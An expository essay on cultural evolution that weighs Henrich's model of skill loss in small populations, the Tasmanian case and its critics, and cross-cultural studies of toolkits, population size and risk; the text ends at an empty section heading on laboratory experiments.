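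Defenders of copying concede part of this. Boyd and colleagues say that understanding helps a learner ignore irrelevant features, such as the colour of a good archer's bow, though a rough understanding is enough. They leave open whether techniques usually need to be passed on with causal explanations. Derex and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, argue instead that learning a technique from a neighbour saves most of the time and energy needed to work it out, even for someone who could in principle do so. This argument holds even if everyone eventually understands the techniques they learn.

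Present evidence suggests that people improve techniques through both copying and reasoning, with copying contributing more when the technique is opaque. Copying can improve a device even when there is nothing to understand, and reasoning speeds this up, mainly at the beginning. Reasoning might matter much more for inventing something new, which the wheel experiments did not test. Saral and colleagues point out that their task only involved adjusting an existing design.

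### The ecological view of culture

A 2025 target article by Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André in *Evolution and Human Behavior* makes a broader challenge. It sets out an ecological approach to culture and questions whether culture is a form of inheritance at all. They compare culture to a forest. Trees grow in shade and soil that earlier trees produced, but biologists do not conclude that forests have a second system of heredity. In a passage that André (2025) shared, culture likewise "is not a transmitted substance" but a setting that builds up from many people's overlapping actions. On this view, people work out what suits them in that setting, and neighbours behave alike largely because they face the same conditions.

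One of several replies, *Ecology and the production of cultural materials* (2025), supports the approach because "inheritance" is an ambiguous word for what happens to cultural materials. It applies the approach to violence between groups and to the belief that misfortune has mystical causes. These are favourable examples because both occur in societies with little contact, which makes it plausible that people keep arriving at them independently.

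Tennie (2025) makes the main objection in the title of a reply, *Ecological frameworks should not deny the importance of transmission*. The objection carries some weight coming from Tennie, who has argued that apes reinvent most of their traditions and that humans differ because they copy know-how. Tomasello (2025) also responded to the article, in *Specifically human culture*.

Some of the disagreement is over the definition of social learning. Here the term includes learning from what other people leave behind, so a person who adapts to a setting full of other people's tools is already learning socially. The disagreement becomes substantive when a technique is opaque. A Tukanoan girl grows up among graters, pots and women at work, and could perhaps work out from these why her mother grates the roots. But nothing around her shows why the starch has to stand for two days, so if she waits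 because the other women do, she is copying them.

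## The loss of tools in Tasmania

If people copy techniques they only partly understand, each generation has to relearn them accurately or lose them. A society that becomes small or isolated might therefore lose skills its ancestors had. The standard example is Tasmania, an island about 200 kilometres south of the Australian mainland. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people known to anthropologists. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that they had lost technology their ancestors had, and used a mathematical model to show how isolation could have caused the loss.

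### Bone tools, fish and colonial journals

People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Rising water cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. By Henrich's count, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools at European contact. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds of other specialised ones, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and string bags. They also wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians tied wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their exposed skin.

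Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. From about 8,000 years ago these tools became fewer, cruder and less varied. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago. Fish seem to have once supplied about a fifth of the meat in their diet, second only to seals. By 5,000 years ago fish bones were becoming rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they had vanished from sites all over the island. Early European visitors described Tasmanians as amazed at how many fish the sailors caught and disgusted at the thought of eating them.

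Only the bone tools and the fish left remains that archaeologists can date in sequence. Henrich's longer list adds warm clothing, tools with handles, barbed spears, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs, which he says the Tasmanians had probably "lost, or never developed". The list comes largely from comparing what colonists described on the two sides of the strait. Much of the Tasmanian evidence depends on the journals that George Augustus Robinson kept from 1829 to 1834. Britain had begun to colonise the island in 1803, and by Robinson's time war and disease had killed most of its people. If a tool is missing from the journals, Tasmanians may have given it up thousands of years earlier or within living memory, or Robinson may not have seen it.

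The claim that Tasmanians lost clothing is partly inferred from their bone tools. Wear on Palaeolithic bone tools and the way Aboriginal people elsewhere in Australia used such tools suggest that Tasmanians made garments with some of theirs. But bone tools had other uses. ANU Reporter's *Bone tools found in the Kimberley among oldest in Australia* describes one from northern Australia that people used for either skins or baskets, and another that they used to dig up or work resin.

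### How a smaller population could lose a skill

Henrich's model assumes that learners tend to copy the most skilled person they can find. Suppose everyone in a group tries to copy the best toolmaker of the previous generation. Most do worse than that maker because they miss or misremember details, but a few do better, through luck or an experiment that works. The next generation then copies the best of these new makers. In a large group, somebody will probably equal or surpass the old master, but in a small one perhaps nobody will, and the next generation then has a less skilled maker to copy.

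Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α (alpha), is how far a typical copy falls below the original, and the second, β (beta), is how much the copies vary. If a tool is hard to make but everyone makes the same mistakes, α is large and β is small. Henrich assumes that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. This shape appears when the highest value is repeatedly taken from a large sample, much as each generation copies its best member. The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak.

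The change in average skill then follows in three steps.

1. If skill in the older generation follows a Gumbel distribution with spread β, the best of its N members is expected to exceed the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the gain from copying the best person.
2. The typical copy falls short of the best by α, but lucky copies pull the average up by 0.577β. The average loss in copying is therefore α − 0.577β.
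3. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change per generation: −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A population therefore keeps a skill only if N exceeds exp(α/β − 0.577). Variation among learners helps because it occasionally produces a copy better than the original. Henrich derives the result from the Price equation, which divides any evolutionary change into an effect of selection (here, the choice of whom to copy) and an effect of imperfect transmission.

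With β set at 1, the formula gives these changes in average skill per generation for an easier skill and a harder one:

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |

The easier skill needs about 616 learners and the harder one about 4,550. (Henrich describes the harder skill as still improving slightly at 4,000 learners, but the equation gives a value just below zero.) A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers both columns by 1.39, so the harder skill is lost first. Each further point of difficulty multiplies the required number of learners by about 2.7.

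N in the formula is the effective population size, the number of people who can in practice learn from one another. Henrich takes an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at contact, leaves out the children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which reduces N to about 1,000. Leaving out older people, who seldom take up new practices, reduces it to 800. The model explains the loss of tools only if Tasmanian bands exchanged know-how with their neighbours to the north before the sea rose, which would have made N much larger. Otherwise, the flooding of the land bridge did not change N. Know-how does seem to have travelled within the island. In a later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) points out that hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after contact, and that people had long carried a fine stone from one western quarry to sites all along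 the north and west coasts.

The same paper gives an archery example. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains a class of novices, who typically end up with about 30, so α is 120, and β is 20. The best student then trains the next class. The formula puts the best student's expected score at about 180 in a class of 1,000, which is better than the grandmaster's, and about 88 in a class of 10.

In the model, some skills can also improve while others decline, which fits one part of the Tasmanian record. Stone tools became smaller and finer during the isolation, and people made them from material brought from farther away. Henrich explains that a population can stay above the threshold for simple skills while falling below the threshold for complex ones. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool. Without those measurements, a skill might be called simple only because it survived, which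 would make the prediction true by definition.

The predicted speed of the decline is another difficulty. With 1,000 learners, the harder skill in the table would decline so fast that after five generations the best maker would be worse than the average maker had been at the start, but bone tools took more than 4,000 years to disappear. Henrich would presumably answer that tools get simpler as skill declines, which makes them easier to copy and slows the decline. This is reasonable, but it means the equation alone is little help in predicting how long a loss should take.

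### Were the tools good enough?

The anthropologist Dwight Read doubted that the Tasmanians had lost anything they needed, arguing in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that they had "tools sufficient for the tasks at hand". In Read's alternative model, people weigh the benefit of a skill against the time it takes to learn. They drop skills when they change how they get food or when another technology becomes available, and a shortage of experts to copy plays little part. Other researchers had already made similar arguments about particular losses. One suggested that grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothing did, and another that fishing was not worth the effort when there were seals and muttonbirds to catch.

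Henrich replies mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Its islands are colder than Tasmania but otherwise similar, and the Ona and Yahgan peoples also lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land mammals. They fished with lines, spears and nets. They hunted with bows, slings, snares and four kinds of barbed spear, and wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. They used grease too, often on the inside of their robes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with the larger societies to the north.

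The comparison with the Fuegians counts against the idea that nets and warm clothes aren't worth making on a cold, wet coast. It is weaker evidence about why the Fuegians had more tools, because they differed from the Tasmanians in history as well as population size.

Henrich also asks how a young Tasmanian could have worked out that boomerangs were not worth the effort of learning when nobody on the island used one. People would have had to start learning and then give up, which would have left half-made tools behind, but archaeologists do not find heaps of half-made bone tools from the later period. This explains well why nobody took up a tool again after it had gone. It works less well for the period when people were giving up bone points, because they still made them and knew how much work they took.

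Read had also compared the toolkits of foraging peoples and found that climate explained much of the difference between them. Henrich objected that Read had raised the figure for Tasmania's effective temperature, a measure of warmth and its seasonal spread, from 12.6 to 19.1, which would class the island as tropical. Henrich used the original figure and added up the parts in the most complex tool of each of four types. Tasmania scored 7, compared with about 27 expected for its climate. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, also scored well below expectation. The people of Groote Eylandt, a northern island that did have contact with the mainland, scored close to expectation. But the Andaman Islanders had more complex tools than expected, and Henrich could only suggest that they might have had enough contact with Asia. His explanation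 is hard to refute if unrecorded contact can account for any small island with complex tools.

In a second reply, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read accepted the mathematics but argued that the model did not apply to real foragers because it relied on an invalid assumption.

### The exchange of 2016

Ten years later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, renewed the criticism with three main objections. The first was that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and later perhaps from a variety of other people. In earlier simulations in Vaesen (2012), *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied the majority, and had an effect only within a certain range when they copied at random. New simulations showed no effect when everyone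 copied a parent of the same sex.

Henrich, Boyd and seven others replied in the same journal with *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argue that the studies of parental teaching describe two stages, in which children first learn from a parent and later turn to someone better if they find one. Among the Aka, foragers of central Africa, people learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans as well as from their parents. The researchers add that assuming learners copy the best person is cautious, because a population whose learners often pick the wrong person will lose skills more easily.

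The caution is about whether a skill declines, whereas Vaesen and colleagues asked whether population size affects that decline. A skill passed only from parent to child could deteriorate as fast in a nation as in a village.

Henrich's 2004 paper already included some parental teaching. If a proportion p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the whole formula is multiplied by p, which slows the change but leaves the threshold the same. Vaesen and colleagues effectively set p to zero, and their critics say that even a little copying of successful people restores the effect.

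However, this version of the formula gives no change when p is zero, so it assumes that children on average lose nothing when they copy a parent. If they instead copied a parent as badly as they copy an expert, then with 4,000 learners, half of them copying parents, the easier skill in the table would decline by about 2.3 a generation instead of improving by 1.87. Parents teach for years, so their children may well lose less than this. But unless learning at home is nearly perfect, the threshold rises, and the easier skill would need far more people than Tasmania ever had.

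The second objection is about the word "complexity". Vaesen and colleagues say that Henrich's argument works only if a complex tool means one that is hard to copy. Complexity can also mean the number of parts a tool has or, following the economist Herbert Simon, how much those parts depend on one another. The Inuit bow is complex in Simon's sense, because a bowyer who changed its thickness might also have to change the sinew backing. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population had a much more limited role in models that used Simon's definition. Henrich and colleagues answer that the original model was about skill and did not use the word "complexity", and that counting parts is just a convenient way to test it. This is a fair reply, but learners may be unable to improve a skill by copying the best person and making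 small changes when every part of the skill depends on the others, so the result from Simon's definition still limits where the model applies.

Vaesen and colleagues also question Henrich's assumption that a population switches to simpler methods when its skill declines. If people who catch 100 fish a day with nets lose some members to disease and can then catch only 90, they might switch to a simpler method. But they might also accept the smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed, or they might practise more, eat other things or trade with neighbours. The Tasmanians could not trade with neighbours, but the other options were open to them.

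Their third objection is the strongest, because it concerns what the Tasmanians made. Bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough stone. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and made necklaces of pierced shells. All of this looks harder than sharpening a bone. If a shrinking pool of learners loses the most difficult skills first, the Tasmanians should have lost these skills before bone-point making.

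A defender could say the bone points were only the durable part of a more difficult technology, such as fitted clothing, and the rest rotted away. The wear on old bone tools gives this some support, but it can't show how hard the clothing was to make. Henrich and colleagues left the archaeology of Tasmania to a separate paper, saying it was one case among many and that "little hinges on this single example". They pointed to laboratory experiments and evidence from languages, and argued that comparisons of toolkits across societies had often used census counts where they needed effective population sizes. The last reply in the journal was Vaesen and colleagues' *The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*.

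The two sides disagree even about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes crude craft, half canoe and half raft, which women sometimes pulled along while swimming beside them in the cold water. Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of the coast. Researchers would need old boats to tell whether Tasmanian boatbuilding had declined, but boats made of bark do not last.

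### Seal guts, fire and Rhys Jones

Much of the story of decline comes from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who dug in Tasmania in the summer of 1963–64 and wrote a doctoral thesis, *Rocky Cape and the problem of the Tasmanians* (1971). Earlier scholars tended to assume that nothing on the island ever changed. In 1929 one of them called the Tasmanians "an unchanging people in an unchanging environment" (quoted in a Tasmanian Historical Research Association presentation on the misuse of such sources). Jones showed that change had occurred and interpreted it as degeneration.

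Bassett (2004), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Tasmanian Fishing*, argues that the fish bones came from the stomachs of young seals that people butchered at a few unusual sites. If so, the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich, responding to an earlier version of this idea, asks why seal bones continue up to European contact although fish bones stop earlier. Bassett's argument suggests a possible answer, since people could have kept killing seals after they stopped butchering young ones at those sites.

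Disspain, Manne and Lambrides, in *There were plenty of fish in the sea*, summarise an analysis of fish bones about 8,000 years old from two sites at Rocky Cape. The bones came from wrasse, conger eel and leatherjacket, which live on rocky reefs, and from mullet, whiting and freshwater eel, which live in bays and estuaries. The analyst, Sarah Colley, thought that people had caught the reef fish in baited box traps and the others in traps that filled and drained with the tide. If she was right, the Tasmanians gave up a fairly elaborate technology. But she inferred the methods from the habits of the fish, and the inference holds only if people caught the fish.

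Henrich says that the argument does not depend on fishing, because if Tasmanians never fished, fishing merely becomes something they never invented rather than something they lost. But a people who never developed nets may be evidence that small populations invent little, not that they lose what they have. Without fishing, the remaining dated evidence for loss is the bone points.

Even if Tasmanians did fish and then stopped, they may have had reasons other than incompetence. Jones thought they chose to stop, though unwisely. The disgust that Europeans reported could have been a taboo, in which case people might have stopped fishing while they still knew how. Henrich thinks the disgust came later, among people who had grown up without seeing anyone eat fish, which are slimy and smelly. The surviving accounts can't show whether the disgust came before or after people stopped fishing. *The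 polemics of eating fish in Tasmania* uses a little-used source, the amateur scientist Ernest Westlake's notes from interviews with 95 Tasmanians, Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal, between 1908 and 1910. The interviews took place more than a century after colonisation began.

The best-known claim about Tasmania, that its people had forgotten how to make fire, has the least evidence. Jones made it in 1977, relying on a few historical sources, all of them ambiguous. Taylor explains in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* that archaeology could hardly settle the question, since the only possible physical evidence is traces on stones that people may have used to strike sparks. Taylor thinks the idea spread because Jones was persuasive and popular. In the 1977 paper, Jones also wondered whether the Tasmanians had been "doomed to a slow strangulation of the mind", and *The Last Tasmanian*, a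 successful film that Jones narrated, brought the theory to a wide public. The film's title was wrong, since Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community.

In a footnote, Henrich calls the claim that Tasmanians could not make fire uncertain at best, citing later research that suggests at least some groups could when Europeans arrived. Jones's phrase conflicts with Henrich's model, which assumes that everyone has the same mental abilities and explains any loss by the number of people they can learn from.

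### Lost canoes and kayaks

People elsewhere also seem to have lost useful technology. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected examples from the Pacific, which Henrich cites. The people of the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seagoing canoes. By Rivers's time they had only flimsy bamboo craft that were useless for fishing and could not reach other island groups. Suitable wood was available, and it is hard to see why islanders would not want good canoes. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of building them. They were slowly recovering it in the mid-nineteenth century, but their new canoes were still cruder than the old ones.

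A more recent case, with witnesses, is that of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. Boyd and colleagues describe how an epidemic struck this small, isolated group in the 1820s and killed many of the older people, who knew the most. For about 40 years the survivors could not make kayaks or bows, though they remembered both. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The kayaks they built afterwards at first resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island, which suggests that they learned the design from the visitors rather than recovering their own from memory.

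The Greenland case is better evidence of loss than anything from Tasmania, because it happened within a lifetime and the people concerned could describe it. But it differs from the loss in Henrich's model, where everyone has an expert to learn from and skill declines through a long series of slightly worse copies. In Greenland the experts died, and much of what they knew died with them. Henrich calls accidental losses of this kind cultural drift and argues that they cannot explain Tasmania, since someone ought to have reinvented a useful tool in the thousands of years that followed. The group in Greenland went 40 years without a kayak, which suggests that reinvention may be harder than he assumes, although that is a very short time compared with the Tasmanian record.

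An explanation like Read's could also apply in Greenland. If colder years had left less open water, kayaks might have been little use even before the epidemic, and people would have had less reason to rebuild them afterwards. This would not explain the loss of bows so easily. The Polar Inuit also took up kayaks again soon after someone could teach them, so kayaks were useful by the 1860s at least.

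## Population size and toolkits in the Pacific and among foragers

Tasmania and north-west Greenland are single cases, and other small societies may have kept complicated tools without attracting notice. A better test is to count the tools of many societies in the same way and compare the counts with their populations. Kline and Boyd did this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) for ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact, counting only the tools people used to get food from the sea. Two earlier comparisons had found no effect of population, but they covered peoples on continents and lacked figures on how much contact those peoples had with their neighbours.

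### Ten island societies

| Society | Population | Contact with others | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
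| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. The theory predicts this flattening curve, since in Henrich's formula skill rises with the logarithm of population. On logarithmic scales, the best straight line through the ten points has a slope of about 0.27, so doubling the population goes with about 21 percent more kinds of tool, and a tenfold increase with about 87 percent more. The correlation is 0.81.

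The sample has only ten societies, and Hawaii's population is far larger than the others. McElreath (2019) used the same data in a statistics lecture and found that Hawaii had more influence on the fitted curve than any other society. Without Hawaii, the correlation between population and number of tools falls to 0.72, which would still arise by chance only about three times in a hundred. The fitted line also becomes steeper and predicts about 110 kinds of tool for Hawaii, compared with the 71 recorded. The trend therefore holds among the smaller populations, but Hawaii is the only evidence for how much a very large population adds. The result for parts per tool is weaker, because its correlation with population drops from 0.73 to 0.58 without Hawaii, which could be chance with only nine cases.

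Contact seems to help too. Four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than the line predicts for their population, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. The exceptions were the high-contact Trobriand Islands and low-contact Tikopia. The Trobriands had fewer kinds of tool than Tikopia, despite having 8,000 people to Tikopia's 1,500. If contact made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the theory would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

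Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, acknowledge that the effect of population size held after Kline and Boyd controlled for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society. Read disagrees, arguing in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Pacific nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

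The direction of cause is also uncertain. Good fishing tools can feed more people, and people on a crowded island have a reason to devise better tools. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, describe an older tradition in archaeology that explains complex technology as a response to pressure on food supplies. This explanation predicts much the same correlation between population and toolkits without assuming anything about how people copy one another.

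### Foragers and the risk of going hungry

Among foragers, the main rival explanation is risk. Robin Torrence argued that people make more specialised tools when they are at greater risk of going without food, and specialised tools tend to have more parts. The Netsilik lived in small groups, but a hunter might wait hours for one seal, and losing it could mean going without food, so a harpoon with a detachable head was worth the effort.

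Researchers usually estimate risk from climate, often using effective temperature, which equals (18W − 10C) / (W − C + 8), where W and C are the average temperatures of the warmest and coldest months in degrees Celsius. A tropical place with monthly averages between 24 and 28 °C has a value of 22, while an Arctic one with averages between −30 and 8 °C has a value of about 9.7. A low value means a short growing season and, presumably, a greater risk that food will run out.

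By 2016, eight studies had tested population alongside at least one rival explanation. Collard and colleagues reviewed them all:

| What the researchers compared | What best explained the differences |
|---|---|
| 10 Pacific island societies | Population |
| 40 farming and herding societies | Population |
| 20 forager societies from several continents | Risk |
| The same 20 societies, with extra measures | Risk, then mobility |
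| 49 forager societies, worldwide and by region | Risk |
| 85 forager societies in western North America | Risk |
| Types of projectile point in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Global temperature |
| A change of fishing method in California, 950 to 700 years ago | Changed returns from fishing |

Collard and colleagues conclude that more than two-thirds of the tests fail to support the population hypothesis. The two tests that support it used data on people who produced their own food, while the six that fail to support it used data on foragers. This matters for prehistory because everyone lived by foraging until about 12,000 years ago.

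The count overstates the evidence, because two of the six studies used the same 20 societies, and a sample that small can easily miss a moderate effect. In the sample of 49, larger populations had more elaborate toolkits on some measures, but this association disappeared when the researchers controlled for risk and mobility.

The Californian study is more informative because it follows a change over time. People switched from nets to hooks and lines, although nets brought in more calories per hour. Population density fell during the same period, as Henrich's model would require. But a gradual loss of skill should have led people slowly back to a familiar method, whereas this switch was fast and involved a new kind of hook. The researchers concluded that netting, which needs a team, was no longer as worthwhile as fishing alone.

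### Why farmers might differ from foragers

The best evidence for the population hypothesis comes from *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, although Collard is one of the hypothesis's leading critics. The study compared 40 farming and herding societies, among them the Hopi, the Tuareg and the Yanomami. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of tool parts. Adding rainfall and effective temperature raised these figures only to 30 and 41 percent.

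The 2013 study offers three possible reasons for the contrast with foragers. Farmers depend less on wild food, so the risks that shape a hunter's toolkit may matter less to them. Foragers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for their small numbers. Or population may matter only above some threshold, since the largest forager society in the sample of 20 had about 12,000 people and many farming societies were much larger. The Pacific figures fit a threshold poorly, because the trend appears among nine islands with at most 17,500 people each, seven of which had fewer than 12,000.

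Risk and population may also be different kinds of cause. *Expanding the causal menu* (Planer and Pain, 2024) uses the example of lighting a fire. Both the match and the oxygen are causes, but only the match explains why the fire started when it did, because the oxygen was already there. Similarly, a comparison of societies can detect only causes that vary among them. The Pacific islands had fairly similar climates and very different populations, whereas the forager societies came from several continents and were all fairly small. A people might need both a reason to make harpoons and enough learners to pass on the skill. However, the 40 farming and herding societies also lived in many climates, and climate predicted almost nothing about their tools, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

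Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialists could explain the results among food producers. Large societies tend to have blacksmiths, carpenters and other specialists, who can master more difficult work because they do not have to learn everything else. More specialists would mean more complex tools even though fewer people practised each craft. Neither of the two supporting studies allowed for specialisation.

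Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations divided into guilds, each with its own tools. Dividing the work lets a population know more than any one person can remember, but fewer people then know each tool, so it is more easily lost. Populations of 100 or 250 had the most tools when everyone learned the same things. With 500 people or more, some division into guilds produced more tools, and populations with ten guilds had more tools than undivided ones above 813 people.

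Specialisation also made the size of the toolkit less stable. When the researchers let a population of 800 vary between 600 and 1,000, the number of tools ranged from 1,520 to 3,580 with ten guilds, but only from 2,140 to 2,850 without them. These figures depend on settings the researchers chose, so they are not estimates for real societies. In records of 900 real societies, the researchers found that larger ones left more crafts, such as metalworking and pottery, to specialists. Neither local plant growth nor its predictability made a clear difference. If specialists explain the farmers' larger toolkits, population size still matters, but not in the way Henrich's model describes.

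### A census and a pool of learners

Henrich's main reply to the forager studies is that they relied on census counts. The effective population size, meaning the number of people who learn from one another, may be much larger or smaller.

Suppose a village has 100 women who weave and 100 men who build canoes. If nobody ever visits, a beginner in either craft can learn from at most 100 people. But if women often marry between this village and three others of the same size, taking their techniques with them, a good way of weaving can spread from any village to the rest over a generation or two. The effective population size for weaving then approaches 400, even though the village's own population hasn't changed. If the men stay where they were born, the effective population size for canoe building is still 100. Trade in finished canoes would raise it somewhat, because a builder can copy the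 shape of a hull, but he may not be able to tell from the canoe how its maker treated the wood.

Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulated occasional contact between groups in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*. In their model, larger groups invent more tools and are less likely to lose each one. With the settings they chose, an isolated group of N people ends up with about 0.001 × N² tools, so 200 people have about 40. When they linked this group to one of 400 people, its toolkit grew to about 135 tools, although hundreds of time steps could pass between migrants. By that formula, an isolated group would need about 367 people to have as many.

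About 55 of the 135 tools existed only in the smaller group, more than it had possessed in isolation. This happened partly because the larger group sometimes lost a tool after the smaller one had adopted it. Contact can therefore enlarge a group's toolkit without making it the same as its neighbour's.

The simulation shows that rare contact could hide a real effect of population size, but it doesn't show how often this has happened. Each simulated migrant knew every tool in the home population, which no real traveller does, though migrants who knew less had about the same effect as fewer migrants. Population size also matters far more in the model than it seems to in the Pacific. In the model, doubling an isolated group's population quadruples its number of tools, whereas the Pacific trend gives an increase of about a fifth.

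Foragers may stay in contact with other groups by moving. Zonker, Padilla-Iglesias and Djurdjevac Conrad (2023), in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, simulated camps in Central Africa over the past 120,000 years. The camps moved towards suitable land, split when they grew too large and merged when they became too small. They preserved varied and elaborate know-how through sharp falls in population because moving kept them from becoming isolated. However, the model favours the survival of know-how by assuming that a camp that takes in another instantly learns everything the newcomers know about improvable techniques.

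Collard and colleagues give two answers to the objection about census counts, one of which is that most of the population figures for foragers came from the same kinds of source as those for farmers, and they did find an effect among farmers. This is only partly convincing, because a census may be a better measure of the people a settled farmer learns from than of those a mobile forager learns from.

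Their other answer is harder to rebut. Forager toolkits tend to be more complex where the land is less productive. For the population hypothesis to explain this, foragers on poor land would need more people to learn from than foragers on rich land, but poor land supports fewer people. Greater mobility could make up some of the difference. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, which tests a related model on ancient rock art, cites evidence that encounters among foragers rise with the square root of population density. People living at a quarter of the density would then meet half as often, so foragers on poor land would still have fewer encounters. The study describes the evidence for applying this relation to contact between ancient communities as relatively weak.

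The population hypothesis could still be right if foragers in harsh places had unusually wide networks, and people who risk hunger have a reason to keep friends far away. But its supporters would need evidence of these networks, which Henrich lacked for the Andaman Islanders.

### What a count of tools leaves out

Most of these studies use a method devised by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, which counts the tools people use directly to get food and the distinct parts in them. A plain digging stick has one part, while a harpoon with a shaft, a detachable head and a line has at least three. Counting in the same way everywhere can change the picture considerably. According to Collard and colleagues, Henrich's figure of hundreds of tools on the Australian mainland came from Rhys Jones's rough estimate for several peoples combined. Oswalt's method gives much smaller differences in the number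 of tools used to get food:

| Aboriginal people | Tools | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and colleagues infer that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the normal range. This is fair for the number of tools, but the toolkits of the Tasmanians and the Tiwi, the two isolated island peoples, had only 15 and 14 parts, while those of the other three societies had between 32 and 63. Five societies are too few to prove much, but these figures fit Henrich's argument better than Collard and colleagues acknowledge. The figures also leave out clothing, baskets and boats, which are important to the dispute over Tasmania.

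Even a perfect count of tools would not measure know-how, because it would miss steps such as the two-day wait in Tukanoan manioc processing. Andersson and Read point out that Henrich's equation describes how well people perform one skill, while the prediction about whole toolkits rests on a further, informal step. A smaller population should lose its most difficult skills first, but only if it had skills close to the limit of what it could maintain. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds no existing dataset that meets its standards for testing whether technology becomes more complex over time. Even detailed family trees of canoes, textiles and bicycles contain no direct information about complexity.

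A toolkit may also be small because its owners have to carry it. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined nearly complete records of the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. The groups owned few kinds of object, perhaps because they moved camp often. Apart from traded materials, few of their possessions contained anything likely to last long in the ground. Tools for preparing food and for working materials were the most likely to leave a trace, while symbolic objects would leave very little. The groups also used different materials, so an archaeologist could mistake a preference for wood over bone for a difference in ability.

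### The Upper Palaeolithic

These problems are most serious for the distant past, where archaeologists have only the objects that survived. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed in 2009 that population growth explains why art, new projectile weapons and other signs of modern behaviour appeared at different times in different regions. In Europe, these signs mark the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, roughly 45,000 years ago. The researchers extended Henrich's model to groups linked by migration, and found that more migration had the same effect as a larger population. They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density Europe had at that time.

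According to Collard and colleagues, the dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. The new behaviours also disappeared for a time in sub-Saharan Africa, between 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, although density did not fall below the supposed threshold. Vaesen and colleagues add that the model predicts improvement whenever a population grows, so there was no reason to look for one critical density.

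Later estimates from whole genomes fit the proposal worse. They suggest that the new behaviours appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking and in Europe when numbers were unusually low. But genetic estimates reflect how many people left descendants, and people can also learn from neighbours they never have children with. Shellfish remains from South Africa provide a separate check, because heavy gathering leaves fewer shellfish to reach full size. The shells did not become smaller until the Later Stone Age, so they show no sign of population growth during the earlier bursts of complex behaviour.

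## Laboratory groups of different sizes and connections

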